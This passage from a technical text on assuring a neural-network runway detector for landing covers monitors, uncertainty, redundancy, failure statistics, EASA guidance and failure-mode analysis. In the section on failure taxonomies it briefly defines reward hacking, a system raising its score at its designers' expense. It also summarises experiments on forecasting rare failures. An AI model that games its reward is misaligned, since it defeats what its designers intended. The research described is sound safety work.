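An out-of-distribution detector checks whether an image differs too much from the training images. Cima and colleagues make this technique central because a model's tested performance carries over to flight only if the test images and the in-flight images come from the same distribution. They treat the detector as a statistical test with two error rates, one for rejecting familiar images and one for accepting unfamiliar ones. It can provide evidence that an image is unfamiliar, but not a definite answer.

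Images are difficult to test directly because they contain so many values. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432, and the images a camera could record are a tiny, irregular part of all possible combinations. Engineers therefore reduce each image to a few numbers and test those. They can choose the numbers by hand, such as brightness, contrast and entropy (a measure of how varied the pixel values are). Or they can train an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. A poor reconstruction suggests that the image is unfamiliar.

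Reducing an image to a few numbers makes the test one-sided. If the numbers don't fit the training distribution, neither does the image, but an image whose numbers all fit can still be unfamiliar. For example, images of two runways with different lights may have the same average brightness. Correcting an image before the test can also hide a problem. In an example from Cima and colleagues, software brightens a very dark image to the usual level, but the image may still contain less information than one taken in good light.

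Dario and colleagues tested a simple detector of this type on the artificially corrupted runway images described earlier. It measured brightness, saturation, entropy and the number of edges, and rejected an image if any of these was extreme compared with the training set. With the strongest change in brightness, the network was wrong on 60.5% of images. The detector rejected all of those, but it also rejected all the images that the network had read correctly, so the system would have produced no output. Even with the mildest noise, the detector rejected 99.8% of images, although the network was right about more than two-thirds of them.

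Frosted blur, which imitates looking through frosted glass, had nearly the opposite result. At medium strength, the network was wrong on 38.6% of images, but the detector caught fewer than one in six of these errors. The blur evidently often left the four measurements within their usual ranges.

Out-of-distribution detection tests whether an input resembles the training data, not whether the output is correct. A network can misread a familiar image, and it can also handle an unfamiliar one correctly. If the training set contains many wet runways and the network still makes a 9-metre error on one, the monitor should accept the image because it is in distribution.

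### Monitoring the model's internal state

Engineers can look for signs of error inside the network. Dario and colleagues call this out-of-model-scope monitoring. A model's scope is the set of inputs on which it is correct. Their monitor records the values in the network's last layer when the network correctly detects runways in the training data, sorts these values into groups and draws a boundary around each group. In operation, it rejects any detection whose values fall outside every boundary. Such a monitor presumably has little to examine when the network finds no runway.

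Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, describe a monitor that checks whether the network has found a runway at all. They trained a network to locate four runway corners and then broke its internal activity down into 512 recurring patterns. Patterns that occurred at similar rates in all four image sources counted as content, such as runway edges and threshold markings. Patterns that depended on the source counted as style, such as the colours of a particular satellite map. The monitor checks whether enough of the content patterns are present in an image.

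They tested the monitor on crops from approach images. It had to recognise crops that contained the runway and reject crops that excluded all four corners. Using only 34 of the 512 patterns, it achieved an AUROC of 0.96, which means that if one crop of each type is picked at random, the monitor gives the crop with the runway a higher score 96% of the time. A monitor this good could prevent many offsets from being calculated when the crop has no runway in it. But the test did not measure whether the monitor can tell an accurate offset from a 9-metre error when the runway is visible.

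### Measured detection and false-alarm rates

Dario and colleagues also ran a domain check, an out-of-distribution detector and an out-of-model-scope monitor on their 2,212 uncorrupted test images. The network was wrong on 20.2% of these. They counted a detection as correct only if the detected and true boxes overlapped by at least 70%, whereas Bougacha and colleagues required 50%.

They report their results as shares of all images. Dividing these by the shares of wrong and correct images gives the detection and false-alarm rates.

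| Monitor | Wrong outputs caught | Good outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Domain check | 23% | 20% |
| Out-of-distribution detector | 20% | 19% |
| Out-of-model-scope monitor | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 48% | 39% |

A monitor that rejected a fifth of all images at random would reject a fifth of the wrong outputs and a fifth of the good ones. On these images, the domain check and the out-of-distribution detector did hardly any better than chance. The monitor inside the network did clearly better, but still missed four out of five errors.

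The three monitors together caught nearly half of the errors, but the outputs they let through were only slightly more reliable: about 17.7% were wrong, compared with 20.2% without any monitor. If the monitors had the same detection and false-alarm rates on the 10,000 outputs of the invented example, 52 wrong outputs would remain on the display and about 3,900 outputs would be blank.

These figures come from deliberately simple monitors and a small network trained on images of 22 runways, so better designs can probably improve on them. The domain check's false-alarm rate also depends partly on how a false alarm is defined, because the monitor is supposed to reject any image outside the operational design domain, even when the network is right. Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors of this kind reject too many good outputs for safety-critical use.

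### Uncertainty estimates

Many models can estimate the uncertainty of their outputs. The runway detector might report 7 metres right, give or take 0.6 metres, and a monitor could blank the display whenever the margin exceeded 3 metres. This works well when haze makes the runway edges faint and the margin grows, but it fails when the network picks the wrong edge and gives a small margin. The monitor would then let the 9-metre error through.

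A margin that is correct on average can still mislead. Cima and colleagues stress that a 95% confidence level applies across many measurements and is not the probability that one particular interval contains the true value. Suppose 5% of images show low sun on wet asphalt. If the detector's intervals contain the true offset in only 57% of those images but 97% of the rest, the overall figure is still 95%.

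EASA distinguishes aleatory uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the data, such as sensor noise or inconsistent labels, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, such as when the training set contains too few wet runways. It wants applicants to list and classify the sources of both, keep aleatory uncertainty as small as practical, and assess its effects on the system. Epistemic uncertainty falls under the assurance of data and training. It seems more likely to produce confident errors, because a network trained without any wet runways has had no chance to learn how inaccurate its outputs are for them.

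A system can also check whether the network's outputs are consistent with one another. Satellite navigation receivers do this with receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), which uses surplus satellites to find a faulty signal. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) applies the idea to the four corners of a runway, which provide eight image coordinates, while the camera's position and orientation have only six unknowns. If the network misplaces one corner, there may be no camera position and orientation from which the known runway would look like that.

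*Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (2026) calculates a protection level, an upper bound on the position error that could escape the consistency check. For the runway detector, a monitor could blank the display whenever this bound exceeded the safety threshold of 8 metres. The bound is proportional to the noise in the corner positions, so doubling the noise would raise a 5-metre bound to 10 metres and blank the display.

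The bound holds only for the faults the analyst considered, such as one or two misplaced points, and it depends on a realistic estimate of how often points are misplaced. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* leaves validation on runway images to future work. The 2025 study found that its uncertainty estimates were slightly overconfident even on normal images, and that the consistency check worked less well as the errors in the different corners became more correlated. In the extreme case, the network finds all four corners of a parallel runway with the same dimensions, and the check misses the error because the corners are consistent with one another.

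### Comparison with an independent source

The best defence against a confident wrong answer inside the domain is usually a source of data that does not depend on the image. Cima and colleagues describe an automated taxiing system in which a neural network follows the centreline. A monitor can stop the aircraft if satellite and inertial navigation place it too far outside the safety margins, if a conventional vision algorithm gives a different result from the network, or if an autoencoder flags the image as unfamiliar. The designers did not trust the autoencoder enough to let safety depend on it.

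The source that checks the detector can be less accurate than the detector, so it need not be good enough to replace it. Suppose satellite navigation gives the lateral offset to within 3 metres, and the monitor blanks the display when the two figures differ by more than 5 metres. Detector errors above 8 metres always trigger the monitor, because the satellite error can offset at most 3 metres of them, while errors below 2 metres never do. Between 2 and 8 metres, the result depends on the satellite error, so an offset that is wrong by 4 metres may remain on the display. That error breaks the 3-metre requirement but is below the safety threshold.

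With the 9-metre error, the figures would differ by at least 6 metres, and the pilot would see a blank. The comparison would also catch a frozen camera once the aircraft had moved far enough. It would catch an offset from the wrong parallel runway if the monitor were given the runway the controller had assigned. It would miss an error that affected both sources, such as a wrong runway position in an airport database they both use. With only two sources, the monitor can't identify the wrong one, so a faulty satellite receiver can also blank a correct offset.

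### Two models that are wrong together

A manufacturer might use a second neural network as the independent source. Suppose each of two detectors is wrong on 1% of images, and the display shows an offset only if they agree. The probability of an undetected malfunction is then

*P*(both wrong in the same way) = *p* × *q*,

where *p* is the probability that the first detector is wrong and *q* is the probability that the second then makes a similar error. If errors were independent, *q* would be at most 1%, and at most one image in 10,000 would mislead the pilot. If the second detector repeats half of the first one's errors, the figure is one in 200. The second network has then cut undetected malfunctions only by half.

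*q* may be large even when the two networks have different designs. If both learned from the same images, they share the gaps and wrong labels in that data. If they use the same camera, a dirty lens affects both. Some images are also too difficult for any network.

Two detectors' errors can be correlated simply because some images are harder than others. Suppose 5% of images show wet glare, and each detector is wrong on 10.5% of those and 0.5% of the rest, which gives 1% overall. If the detectors err independently within each group, they are both wrong on 0.05 × 0.105² + 0.95 × 0.005² of all images, or about 0.058%. This is nearly six times the 0.01% given by multiplying the two overall error rates.

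Redundancy therefore protects better against loss than against malfunction. If each detector's processor stops on one approach in 10,000 and the causes are independent, both stop on one approach in 100 million. The manufacturer could guard against malfunctions by adding a third detector and taking a majority vote, but two networks that make the same mistake would outvote a correct one.

Averaging successive images has a similar weakness. Cima and colleagues distinguish two causes of a large error. If a peculiarity of a single image caused it, the next image will probably give a normal result, and a filter can remove the outlier. If the model is weak in that whole region of its domain, the next images will probably give wrong results too. Common filtering methods assume that errors are uncorrelated over time, so a filter may treat a long run of similar errors as confirmation that the result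 is correct.

EASA states in MOC SA-01-9 that an applicant who duplicates a function to improve reliability should take particular care to show that the improvement is real, for example by checking that items which need to be independent have uncorrelated errors. Engineers could run both detectors on 100,000 test images and count how often they are wrong on the same image. If the errors were independent, this would happen about 10 times, but the difference in difficulty between images is enough to raise the count to about 58.

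They would also need to compare the direction of the errors. If one detector is 9 metres too far right and the other 9 metres too far left, the 18-metre disagreement blanks the display. If both are 9 metres too far right, the pilot sees two figures that agree.

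## The probability of a failure mode

The calculations for monitors and paired detectors assumed that a detector is wrong on a fixed share of images, such as 1%. It is not obvious what such a figure means for a frozen model, which is either always right or always wrong on a given image. Engineers have argued for decades over the same question about ordinary software.

### Random inputs to a deterministic program

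Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, trace the randomness to the inputs. They define a function Corr(*d*) that is 1 if the program's output for input *d* is correct and 0 if it is not. Because the program is deterministic, this function never changes. But the inputs arrive according to some probability distribution, so the sequence of correct and incorrect outputs is random too. The probability of failure on demand is the combined probability of all the inputs that the program gets wrong:

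*p* = Σ *P*(*d*), summed over every *d* with Corr(*d*) = 0.

For the runway detector, *d* is an image, and chance enters through which images the camera records, as in Pai's account of learned models.

If the outcomes are independent and *p* stays constant, they form a Bernoulli process, like repeated tosses of the same coin. The first failure then comes, on average, at trial number 1/*p*. Ladkin and Littlewood attach strict conditions to this model:

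- The output depends only on the current input, not on anything left in memory from earlier ones.
- The trials are independent, and the probability of failure does not change.
- Someone detects and records every failure.
- The inputs in future use have the same distribution as those in the test.

They insist that the last condition must hold exactly. A special combination of inputs puts some programs into a maintenance mode, in which they stop doing their critical job. The test records will probably not contain that combination. If it occurs occasionally in a new application, the program will fail at a rate the test could not have revealed, even though every other input is as common as before.

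This condition is stricter than the mathematics requires. If no image is more than twice as common in service as it was in the test, the failure rate can at most double. The maintenance mode breaks even this weaker condition because its input was absent from the test but appears in service. Images of a new kind of runway lighting break it for the same reason.

### The objection from state and environment

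In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, published in the journal of the Safety-Critical Systems Club, Daniels and Tudor (2022) reject this approach for most software. They repeat the familiar point that programs do not wear out, but they mainly dispute the assumption that the probability of success is the same on every run.

One of their examples is a program that works 65,535 times in a row and is certain to fail on the next run, because its 16-bit counter returns to zero and causes a wrong output. Another program mishandles 29 February. If it started running on 1 March 2016, it would have completed 35,040 hours without failure by the end of 28 February 2020 and failed the next day. They also point out that defects cluster in a few components, so finding one defect makes others nearby more likely. They accept the Bernoulli model in special cases, such as a safety interlock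 that consists of pure logic and stores nothing.

DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, only partly supports those who quote it against assigning failure probabilities to software. The passages they quote warn that a software level does not imply a failure rate, and that methods for predicting reliability from development metrics do not yet give trustworthy results. Both warnings concern rates inferred from the development process, not rates measured by running the software on representative inputs.

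Ladkin (2022) replies in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* that Daniels and Tudor never define a trial. The runs of the counter program are not independent, because each one changes the counter. Resetting the memory before each trial removes this problem. In the leap-year example, the date is an input and every future date is outside the observed range, so no sound method would give high confidence about future dates.

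Littlewood and Strigini (*Letter to the Editor*, 2022) separate three matters that they think Daniels and Tudor mix up: misuse of a model, whether the model is valid, and whether there is enough evidence. The leap-year example is misuse. The Bernoulli model is sometimes invalid, but statisticians have more general models for those cases. Lack of evidence is a real limit, and they agree that nobody can demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ before a system enters service, but more modest claims are feasible. The software-based primary protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor needed a probability of failure on demand no worse than 10⁻³, and statistical testing eventually demonstrated this with high confidence.

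The two sides therefore disagree less than the titles suggest. Both accept that a failure rate holds only for the operating profile that produced it. They differ mainly over how often engineers can meet the conditions and what to do when they can't. Daniels and Tudor would rely on better requirements, formal proof and the service record of DO-178C and its predecessor, DO-178B. They report that no airliner has been lost in passenger service because software developed to DO-178B failed to implement its requirements. Littlewood and Strigini answer that appealing to 30 years of experience is itself a loose statistical argument.

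This alternative is much weaker for a learned model, which has no comparable service record. An engineer would also need a formal definition of what a runway looks like in pixels before proving that an offset is correct.

The detector meets some of the conditions fairly well. A frozen network that treats each image separately keeps nothing from one image to the next, like the interlock. If a filter combines successive images, engineers can count the whole sequence of inputs between two resets as one input, as Ladkin and Littlewood do for cyclic functions. Each landing approach is then one trial, provided that the filter restarts each time. After the flight, engineers can find wrong offsets by comparing them with precise satellite positions. The operating profile is the hardest condition to meet, because airports, weather and cameras all change.

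### How many trials a claim needs

If the probability of failure is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

A claim of at most 1 failure in 100,000 therefore needs about 300,000 trials without a failure. At 99% confidence the bound is about 4.6/*n*, so the same claim needs 460,000 trials. The table shows how long a fleet of 500 aircraft would take to complete these trials if each aircraft made four approaches a day.

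| Claimed probability per approach | Failure-free approaches needed (95%) | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 1.5 days |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 150 days |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 41 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 4,100 years |

Before certification there is no fleet to supply data, and one test aircraft flying 20 approaches a day would need 41 years to support the claim of 10⁻⁵ per approach. Simulation is much faster, but simulated images may not have the same distribution as real ones.

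According to Daniels and Tudor, a single failure means the test has to start again. This is true if engineers then correct the program, because the earlier trials tested a different program. If they leave it unchanged, one failure in *n* trials raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the claim of 1 in 100,000 needs about 470,000 trials. The difference matters for learned models because their requirements usually allow some wrong outputs.

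A test can also contain far fewer independent trials than images. At 450 images per approach, 300,000 images come from only 667 approaches. If the model's outputs for images from the same approach tend to be right or wrong together, the test contains little more than 667 independent trials, and the upper bound rises from 0.001% to about 0.45%.

### EASA's nine steps

EASA notes that the probability calculation for conventional digital systems usually covers only the reliability of the input data and of the hardware that runs the code. For a learned component, EASA also expects performance metrics to give a conservative estimate of the probability of each failure mode whenever the safety assessment has to be quantitative (MOC SA-01-7 in Issue 02 of its Concept Paper). MOC SA-01-8 adds an allowance for the model performing worse on new data than on the data the developers used.

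EASA gives a nine-step example of deriving safety requirements from failure modes. The right-hand column applies the steps to the runway detector, using the 8-metre safety threshold and invented figures.

| EASA's step | Runway detector |
|---|---|
| 1. Describe the inputs, the outputs and the conventional processing around the model | Image in, offset out; ordinary code crops the image and filters the offsets |
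| 2. Establish the failure modes | Missing offset, stuck offset, believable wrong offset |
| 3. Choose metrics and provisional thresholds | Share of images with an error above 8 metres, at most 0.15% |
| 4. Translate the metrics into a probability for each failure mode | 100 of 100,000 test images exceed 8 metres, or 0.1% |
| 5. Quantify the generalisation bounds, where applicable, and set margins | Add 0.02 percentage points |
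| 6. Translate the metrics again, with the margins | 0.12% per image |
| 7. Analyse how post-processing changes the probabilities | The filter removes isolated errors but not long runs |
| 8. Study the largest errors and develop mitigations | Most occur in wet glare, so add a satellite comparison or restrict use |
| 9. Derive the safety requirements | Limits on the model's errors, the filter's delay and the comparison's missed detections |

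If the margin in step 5 is too large for the safety assessment, engineers can return to earlier steps. EASA suggests constraining the learning process to get a stronger bound, or changing the system's architecture. Even when the average is good, step 8 requires engineers to look for the parts of the operational design domain where large errors are concentrated.

### In-sample error, out-of-sample error and the gap

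The margin in step 5 depends on three quantities. Let *L* be a measure of how bad an output is. The in-sample error is its average over the *n* examples used to develop the model:

*E*ᵢₙ = (1/*n*) Σ *L*(*f*(*xᵢ*), *yᵢ*).

The out-of-sample error, *E*ₒᵤₜ, is the average of *L* over all the images and true offsets the detector could encounter, weighted by how often each occurs. The generalisation gap is *E*ₒᵤₜ − *E*ᵢₙ. A network that memorised its training images would have an in-sample error of zero but could still have a very large gap.

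EASA asks applicants to define the in-sample error with a metric that reflects the safety hazard. If the metric *L* is 1 for an error above 8 metres and 0 otherwise, the out-of-sample error *E*ₒᵤₜ is the probability that a randomly chosen image produces an error above 8 metres. If *L* is instead the error in metres, *E*ₒᵤₜ is the average error, and a detector with an average error of 40 centimetres could be wrong by 8 metres on as many as 5% of images and exactly right on the rest.

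In *Safety Process for AI-based Application*, a master's thesis written with Leonardo's helicopter division, Dalla Corte (2026) proposes a useful metric, the Exceedance Rate, which counts outputs beyond a threshold. He applies his safety process to a runway alignment system, but leaves converting the rate to a probability of failure per flight hour for future work.

EASA allows two ways of bounding the gap. One relies on the complexity of the model, since a model with more possible settings has more ways of fitting its training data by accident. In a simple version, a developer who chooses among *H* possible models can be 95% confident that the gap is at most

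√((ln *H* + ln 20) / 2*n*).

A network with a million 32-bit parameters has up to 2 to the power of 32 million settings. With 100,000 training images, the formula gives a maximum gap of about 10.5. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound is useless. More refined versions can give tighter bounds, but the example shows why EASA expects some bounds to force excessive margins.

The other way uses images that the developers kept out of training. The average error on these images estimates *E*ₒᵤₜ directly, and differs from it only by chance if the images are independent and come from the right distribution. If the error exceeds 8 metres on 100 of 100,000 such images, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is about 0.118%, which gives the margin in the table. The formula above, with *H* = 1, would give an upper bound of 0.49% for the same test, because it does not account for how rare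 the errors are.

### EASA's two cautions

EASA warns applicants to account for the fact that in-sample and out-of-sample errors are averages. An error rate of 0.1% over all images could be 1.8% on the 5% of images with wet glare and 0.01% on the rest. A pilot approaching a wet runway into the sun faces the higher rate. The bounds on these errors also hold only for almost all data sets. At 95% confidence, up to one in 20 selections of test images will produce a bound that is too low.

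EASA also cautions, in a footnote to the failure-mode guidance, that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is challenging and needs further investigation. An applicant who completes all nine steps has followed one approach that EASA says may be used, but has not shown that the resulting number means the same thing as a valve's failure rate. EASA points out that its existing guidance already accepts imprecise failure rates for hardware if analysts allow for the uncertainty conservatively, but with a valve the analyst usually knows what counts as one trial.

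### One wrong image in 1,000

Step 6 gives a probability per image, but the limits on failure conditions apply per flight hour. Converting between them depends on how the errors are distributed over time.

Suppose that one image in 1,000 has an error above 8 metres, and the display misleads the pilot only if such errors last for 15 images, or 1.5 seconds. If the errors are independent, about 36% of approaches contain at least one bad image, but the probability that 15 given consecutive images are all bad is (10⁻³)¹⁵ = 10⁻⁴⁵. An approach of 450 images has 436 places where such a run could start, so a run would occur about once in 2 × 10⁴² approaches.

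Now suppose that the same bad images are concentrated in one approach in 1,000, where every image is bad, and the other 999 approaches have none. The rate per image is still one in 1,000, but the pilot on the bad approach has a false offset for all 45 seconds. With one approach per two-hour flight, such approaches occur at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴ per flight hour, which is 5,000 times the limit for a hazardous condition. Even if the pilot noticed the error on 99 out of 100 of them, the rate of unnoticed errors would still be 50 times the limit.

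The worst case for this requirement is errors that come in bursts of exactly 15, rather than complete clustering. An approach contains 0.45 bad images on average, and each misleading run takes at least 15, so at most 0.45/15, or 3%, of approaches can contain such a run. Bursts of exactly 15 reach that limit. If a bad image has a 90% chance of being followed by another, about one approach in 100 contains a run of 15 or more.

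Given only the rate per image, the rate per approach could therefore be anywhere from practically zero to 3%. To narrow this range, the manufacturer has to measure how errors follow one another, as STEAM does with its error sequences for cars, or count misleading runs directly, treating each approach as one trial.

Counting approaches makes the test much longer. Under the earlier derivation, the detector may be wrong by more than 8 metres for at least five seconds on one in 10,000 of the approaches where the pilot cannot judge the offset by eye. Supporting the claim that it meets this limit takes 30,000 such approaches without a failure. If one approach in 100 is of that kind, the fleet would need about four years to fly the 3 million approaches required.

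### Estimating failures that the test never contained

Engineers can try to estimate how often a failure will occur, even if it never appeared in a small test, by looking at near misses. A test with no 8-metre errors may still contain errors of 2 or 3 metres, and how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger gives some indication of how often 8-metre errors will occur. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) analyses a method of this kind that Jones and colleagues published in 2025.

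The method gives each test case a risk score and takes the highest scores, typically the top ten. If *S*(*τ*) is the probability of a score above *τ*, it fits a straight line to the logarithm of that probability,

log *S*(*τ*) ≈ *aτ* + *b*,

and extends the line to the number of cases expected in service.

For the detector, the score could be the largest error that lasted for 15 images. Suppose the score exceeds 2 metres ten times and 3 metres once in 1,000 test approaches. Along the line, each additional metre makes an error ten times rarer, so the estimated probability is one in 100,000 approaches for an error above 5 metres and one in 100 million for an error above 8 metres. The 3/*n* rule gives only an upper bound of 0.3% on the probability of an error above 8 metres.

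The extrapolation's precision depends on two assumptions. The first is that the tail of the distribution is close to a straight line on the logarithmic scale, which is true of an exponential distribution but not of a normal one. The second is that the test is large enough to represent the deep tail, including any rare group of cases with high scores.

Schwarzer and Niekum break the forecast error into parts and find that the method usually errs on the safe side by predicting a worst case that is too severe. This tendency holds for nearly any practical choice of how many top scores to use and how far to extrapolate. Tails that fall off faster than an exponential add to this overestimate, and tails that fall off more slowly offset part of it.

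The line can badly underestimate the risk if the test misses a rare failure mode. Suppose that on one approach in 5,000 the detector mistakes a taxiway edge for the runway edge and is wrong by 9 metres. A test of 1,000 approaches has an 82% chance of containing no such case. The line would still predict an error of at least 8 metres only once in 100 million approaches, which is too low by a factor of 20,000. At 60,000 approaches a month, the fleet would encounter the error about 12 times a month. The cruder bound of 0.3% would still be correct, because it assumes nothing about the shape of the tail.

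Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecast. They randomly split a pool of tasks into a small test set and a larger deployment set, then train the model to reduce the difference between the forecast and the actual worst scores. In its simplest form, this training objective often made models more predictable by worsening many of their risk scores, so they blocked any change that would raise the risk on a task.

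The experiments tested the method on a language model that had to keep a password secret and on a simulated agent that had to cross a grid without entering hazardous cells. Both included a rare group of difficult tasks that was usually absent from the small test set but was expected to appear about three times in deployment. The training substantially reduced the forecast error on new tasks without harming performance on the main task.

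These are proof-of-concept experiments, and neither resembles a landing aid. The training pools also contained the rare group, so the results do not show that the method would help with a failure mode that appears nowhere in the developers' data.

Engineers can also test difficult conditions more often than they occur and correct for this afterwards. If wet glare accounts for 5% of approaches, they could fly half of the test approaches in it. Suppose they find misleading runs on 0.2% of those approaches and 0.02% of the others. The estimate for normal service is then 0.05 × 0.2% + 0.95 × 0.02% = 0.029%. Schwarzer and Niekum note that such sampling has to cover every region where failures occur, which generally requires the knowledge that the test is meant to provide. For example, engineers who don't suspect that a taxiway edge can cause failures have no reason to schedule more approaches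 beside one.

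## Failure modes and effects analysis of a model's outputs

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) is a systematic way to identify possible failures, such as mistaking a taxiway's edge for the runway's, before any test reveals them. Analysts ask how each part of a system can fail and trace each failure to its effect on the aircraft. They record the answers in a worksheet with one row for each failure mode.

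### A conventional worksheet

*RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020) describes failure modes and effects analysis in four stages. Analysts identify the failure modes, establish the causes and effects of each, rank the failures by risk, and act on those with the highest risk.

Suppose a hydraulic valve fails ten times per million flight hours. Service records show that it sticks closed in 60% of these cases, sticks open in 30% and leaks in the other 10%. The valve gets three rows, and the first might look like this, turned on its side:

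| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Part and function | Valve that lets fluid reach one of two brake circuits |
| Failure mode | Stuck closed |
| Cause | Dirt in the fluid |
| Rate | 6 × 10⁻⁶ per flight hour |
| Local effect | No fluid passes |
| Effect on the system | One brake circuit lost |
| Effect on the aircraft | Longer landing run |
| Detection | Low-pressure warning |
| Mitigation | Second brake circuit |

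In aviation, analysts compare the rates with the limit for the failure condition the rows contribute to. Analysts in other industries often score each row for occurrence, severity and lack of detectability, then multiply the scores. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) uses these three scores for a medical model. Its occurrence scale runs from below 0.01% ("failure unlikely") to above 5%. Its detectability scale is based on the chance of missing the failure, and runs from less than 1 in 10,000 to more than 1 in 5.

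Such scales are too coarse for an aircraft. A failure on slightly fewer than one approach in 10,000 would get the best occurrence score, but with one approach per two-hour flight, its rate would be about 500 times the limit for a hazardous condition. Multiplying the scores can also hide severity, because a frequent nuisance scored 9 × 2 × 2 gets the same product as a rare disaster scored 2 × 9 × 2.

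### What a model changes

A failure modes and effects worksheet suits a hydraulic valve because the hydraulic system divides into parts with separate functions. Each part has a short list of known failure modes, and each mode has a rate of occurrence. The analyst can study one failure at a time and assume that everything else works.

A network's weights do not have separate functions, and an analyst could not predict the effect of a failure mode such as "weight 48,213 too large". The analyst therefore has to treat the whole machine-learning constituent as one part and describe its outputs.

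The failure modes are also less obvious. The valve has three, but an offset can be wrong by any amount, in either direction, for any length of time. Analysts have to use judgment to group these possibilities into modes.

A valve's service record usually averages over conditions similar to those of its future use. But the detector's failure rate depends so much on weather and lighting that it means little in a worksheet unless the analyst also records the conditions it applies to.

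Finally, studying one failure at a time misses shared causes. Conventional assessments deal with these separately. EASA notes that analysts use common mode analysis to examine development errors as a possible common source of failures. Two copies of a frozen model usually fail from a shared cause, so an analyst who assumes in the worksheet that the spare detector works will often be wrong.

### Modes, causes and effects

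A failure mode is what an observer could see at the component's output. An output nine metres too far right is a failure mode, low sun on wet asphalt is a cause, and the pilot steering towards the runway edge is an effect. These labels depend on the level of the analysis. A frozen image is a failure mode of the camera but a cause of a repeated offset in the detector's output.

Lists of machine-learning failures often mix failure modes with their causes. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a list published by Microsoft, divides failures into intentional ones, which an attacker brings about, and unintentional ones. Most of the unintentional entries name causes. "Common corruption" refers to tilted, zoomed or noisy images that the system cannot handle, and "distributional shift" refers to a change of environment.

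A common corruption such as image noise could make the runway detector output nothing, an offset that is wrong by 9 metres, a false runway or a correct offset, so an analyst who entered "common corruption" as a failure mode would not know what to write in the effect column. "Incomplete testing" is even further from a failure mode. Testing does not change a frozen model's outputs, so poor testing only lets an existing weakness reach service. "Reward hacking" is closer because it describes something the system does, which is to increase the score it was given at the expense of what its designers wanted.

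In a passage reproduced in Boing Boing's *reward hacking* (2019), Siva Kumar and colleagues say they want policy makers to "begin to draw distinctions between causes". Their list has a different purpose from an FMEA worksheet, but its categories can help an analyst fill in the worksheet's cause column.

An FMEA can also have too few modes. The medical FMEA separates causes from modes cleanly, with hardware failure, an unstable model and improper input as the causes of a faulty prediction. But "faulty prediction" then has to cover every wrong output. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* defends this simplicity, arguing that existing advice on failure analysis applies unchanged because learned components have no failure modes of their own.

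There is good reason to use FMEA for learned components, but "incorrect output" is too broad for a single row of the analysis table. An offset that is wrong by 4 metres and one measured from a taxiway by mistake have different effects and are detected in different ways. A useful failure mode groups incorrect outputs that have similar effects and that the same check can catch.

### Listing the ways an output can be wrong

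EASA asks applicants for a list of failure modes but does not supply one. Under MOC SA-01-6 in Issue 02 of its Concept Paper, applicants should establish a taxonomy of the constituent's failures and evaluate the possible failure modes and the means of detecting them. EASA's outline of the safety assessment for aircraft includes a step for identifying failure modes. The parallel outline for organisations that support air traffic control, for example with navigation or surveillance services, names FMEA explicitly.

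A ready-made taxonomy comes from the space industry. ECSS is the body through which the European Space Agency, national agencies and industry associations write common standards. ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024) treats the model as the lowest unit of software, so analysts do not look inside it. They can even start before anyone has decided how to implement the function. The taxonomy has two branches:

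- The function may be missing, wrong or wrongly timed.
- The input or output may have too much or too little data, an incorrect value, a value out of range, or the wrong data type.

ECSS illustrates the taxonomy with a sample table for the function "calculate pressure", but leaves the cause and effect columns empty. A more informative example is a lunar lander whose model estimates the distance to the surface, which determines when the boosters fire. The lander crashes if they fire too late, whereas firing too early burns extra fuel, which the lander should survive if it carries enough. "Wrong distance" therefore needs two rows, one for overestimates and one for underestimates. ECSS gives two possible causes, a failed distance sensor and training data in which some input values were too rare.

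The taxonomy covers interfaces in detail but barely distinguishes between believable wrong answers. It would classify a repeated value, a biased offset, a false runway and an offset from the wrong runway all as "performed wrongly". The input branch also puts causes back into the list of failure modes, since an incorrect value from the camera explains why an offset is bad but does not describe the error in it.

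*Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* (Molloy and McDermid, 2022) divides wrong answers into finer categories. It adapts the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry in which analysts apply guidewords such as "more", "less" and "reverse" to the flow through each pipe. In a perception system, the flow is information about the scene. The table lists the paper's guidewords, with examples for the runway detector.

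| Guideword | Meaning for perception | Runway detector |
|---|---|---|
| No or not | Misses a relevant element | Runway not found |
| More | Reports several elements too many | Joints in the concrete taken for extra centrelines |
| Less | Misses several elements | Most of the threshold markings missed |
| As well as | Reports an element that is not there | Runway seen in a strip of wet grass |
| Part of | Fails to identify an element that is there | One runway edge missed |
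| Other than, instead | Puts an element in the wrong class | Taxiway classed as a runway |
| Reverse | Changes the sign of a value | 2 metres left shown as 2 metres right |
| Early | Identifies an element sooner than necessary | Offset shown before the aircraft has turned towards the runway |
| Late | Identifies an element too late for safe behaviour | Runway found only after the last safe point for a correction |
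| Intermittent | Reports an element in some images but not in others | Offset that comes and goes |

Molloy and McDermid illustrate "more" with a real example, an image from a system that detects runway and taxiway centrelines in bad weather. The system marked joints in the concrete as well as the painted yellow lines. They concede that the first five guidewords overlap and might reduce to false positives and false negatives.

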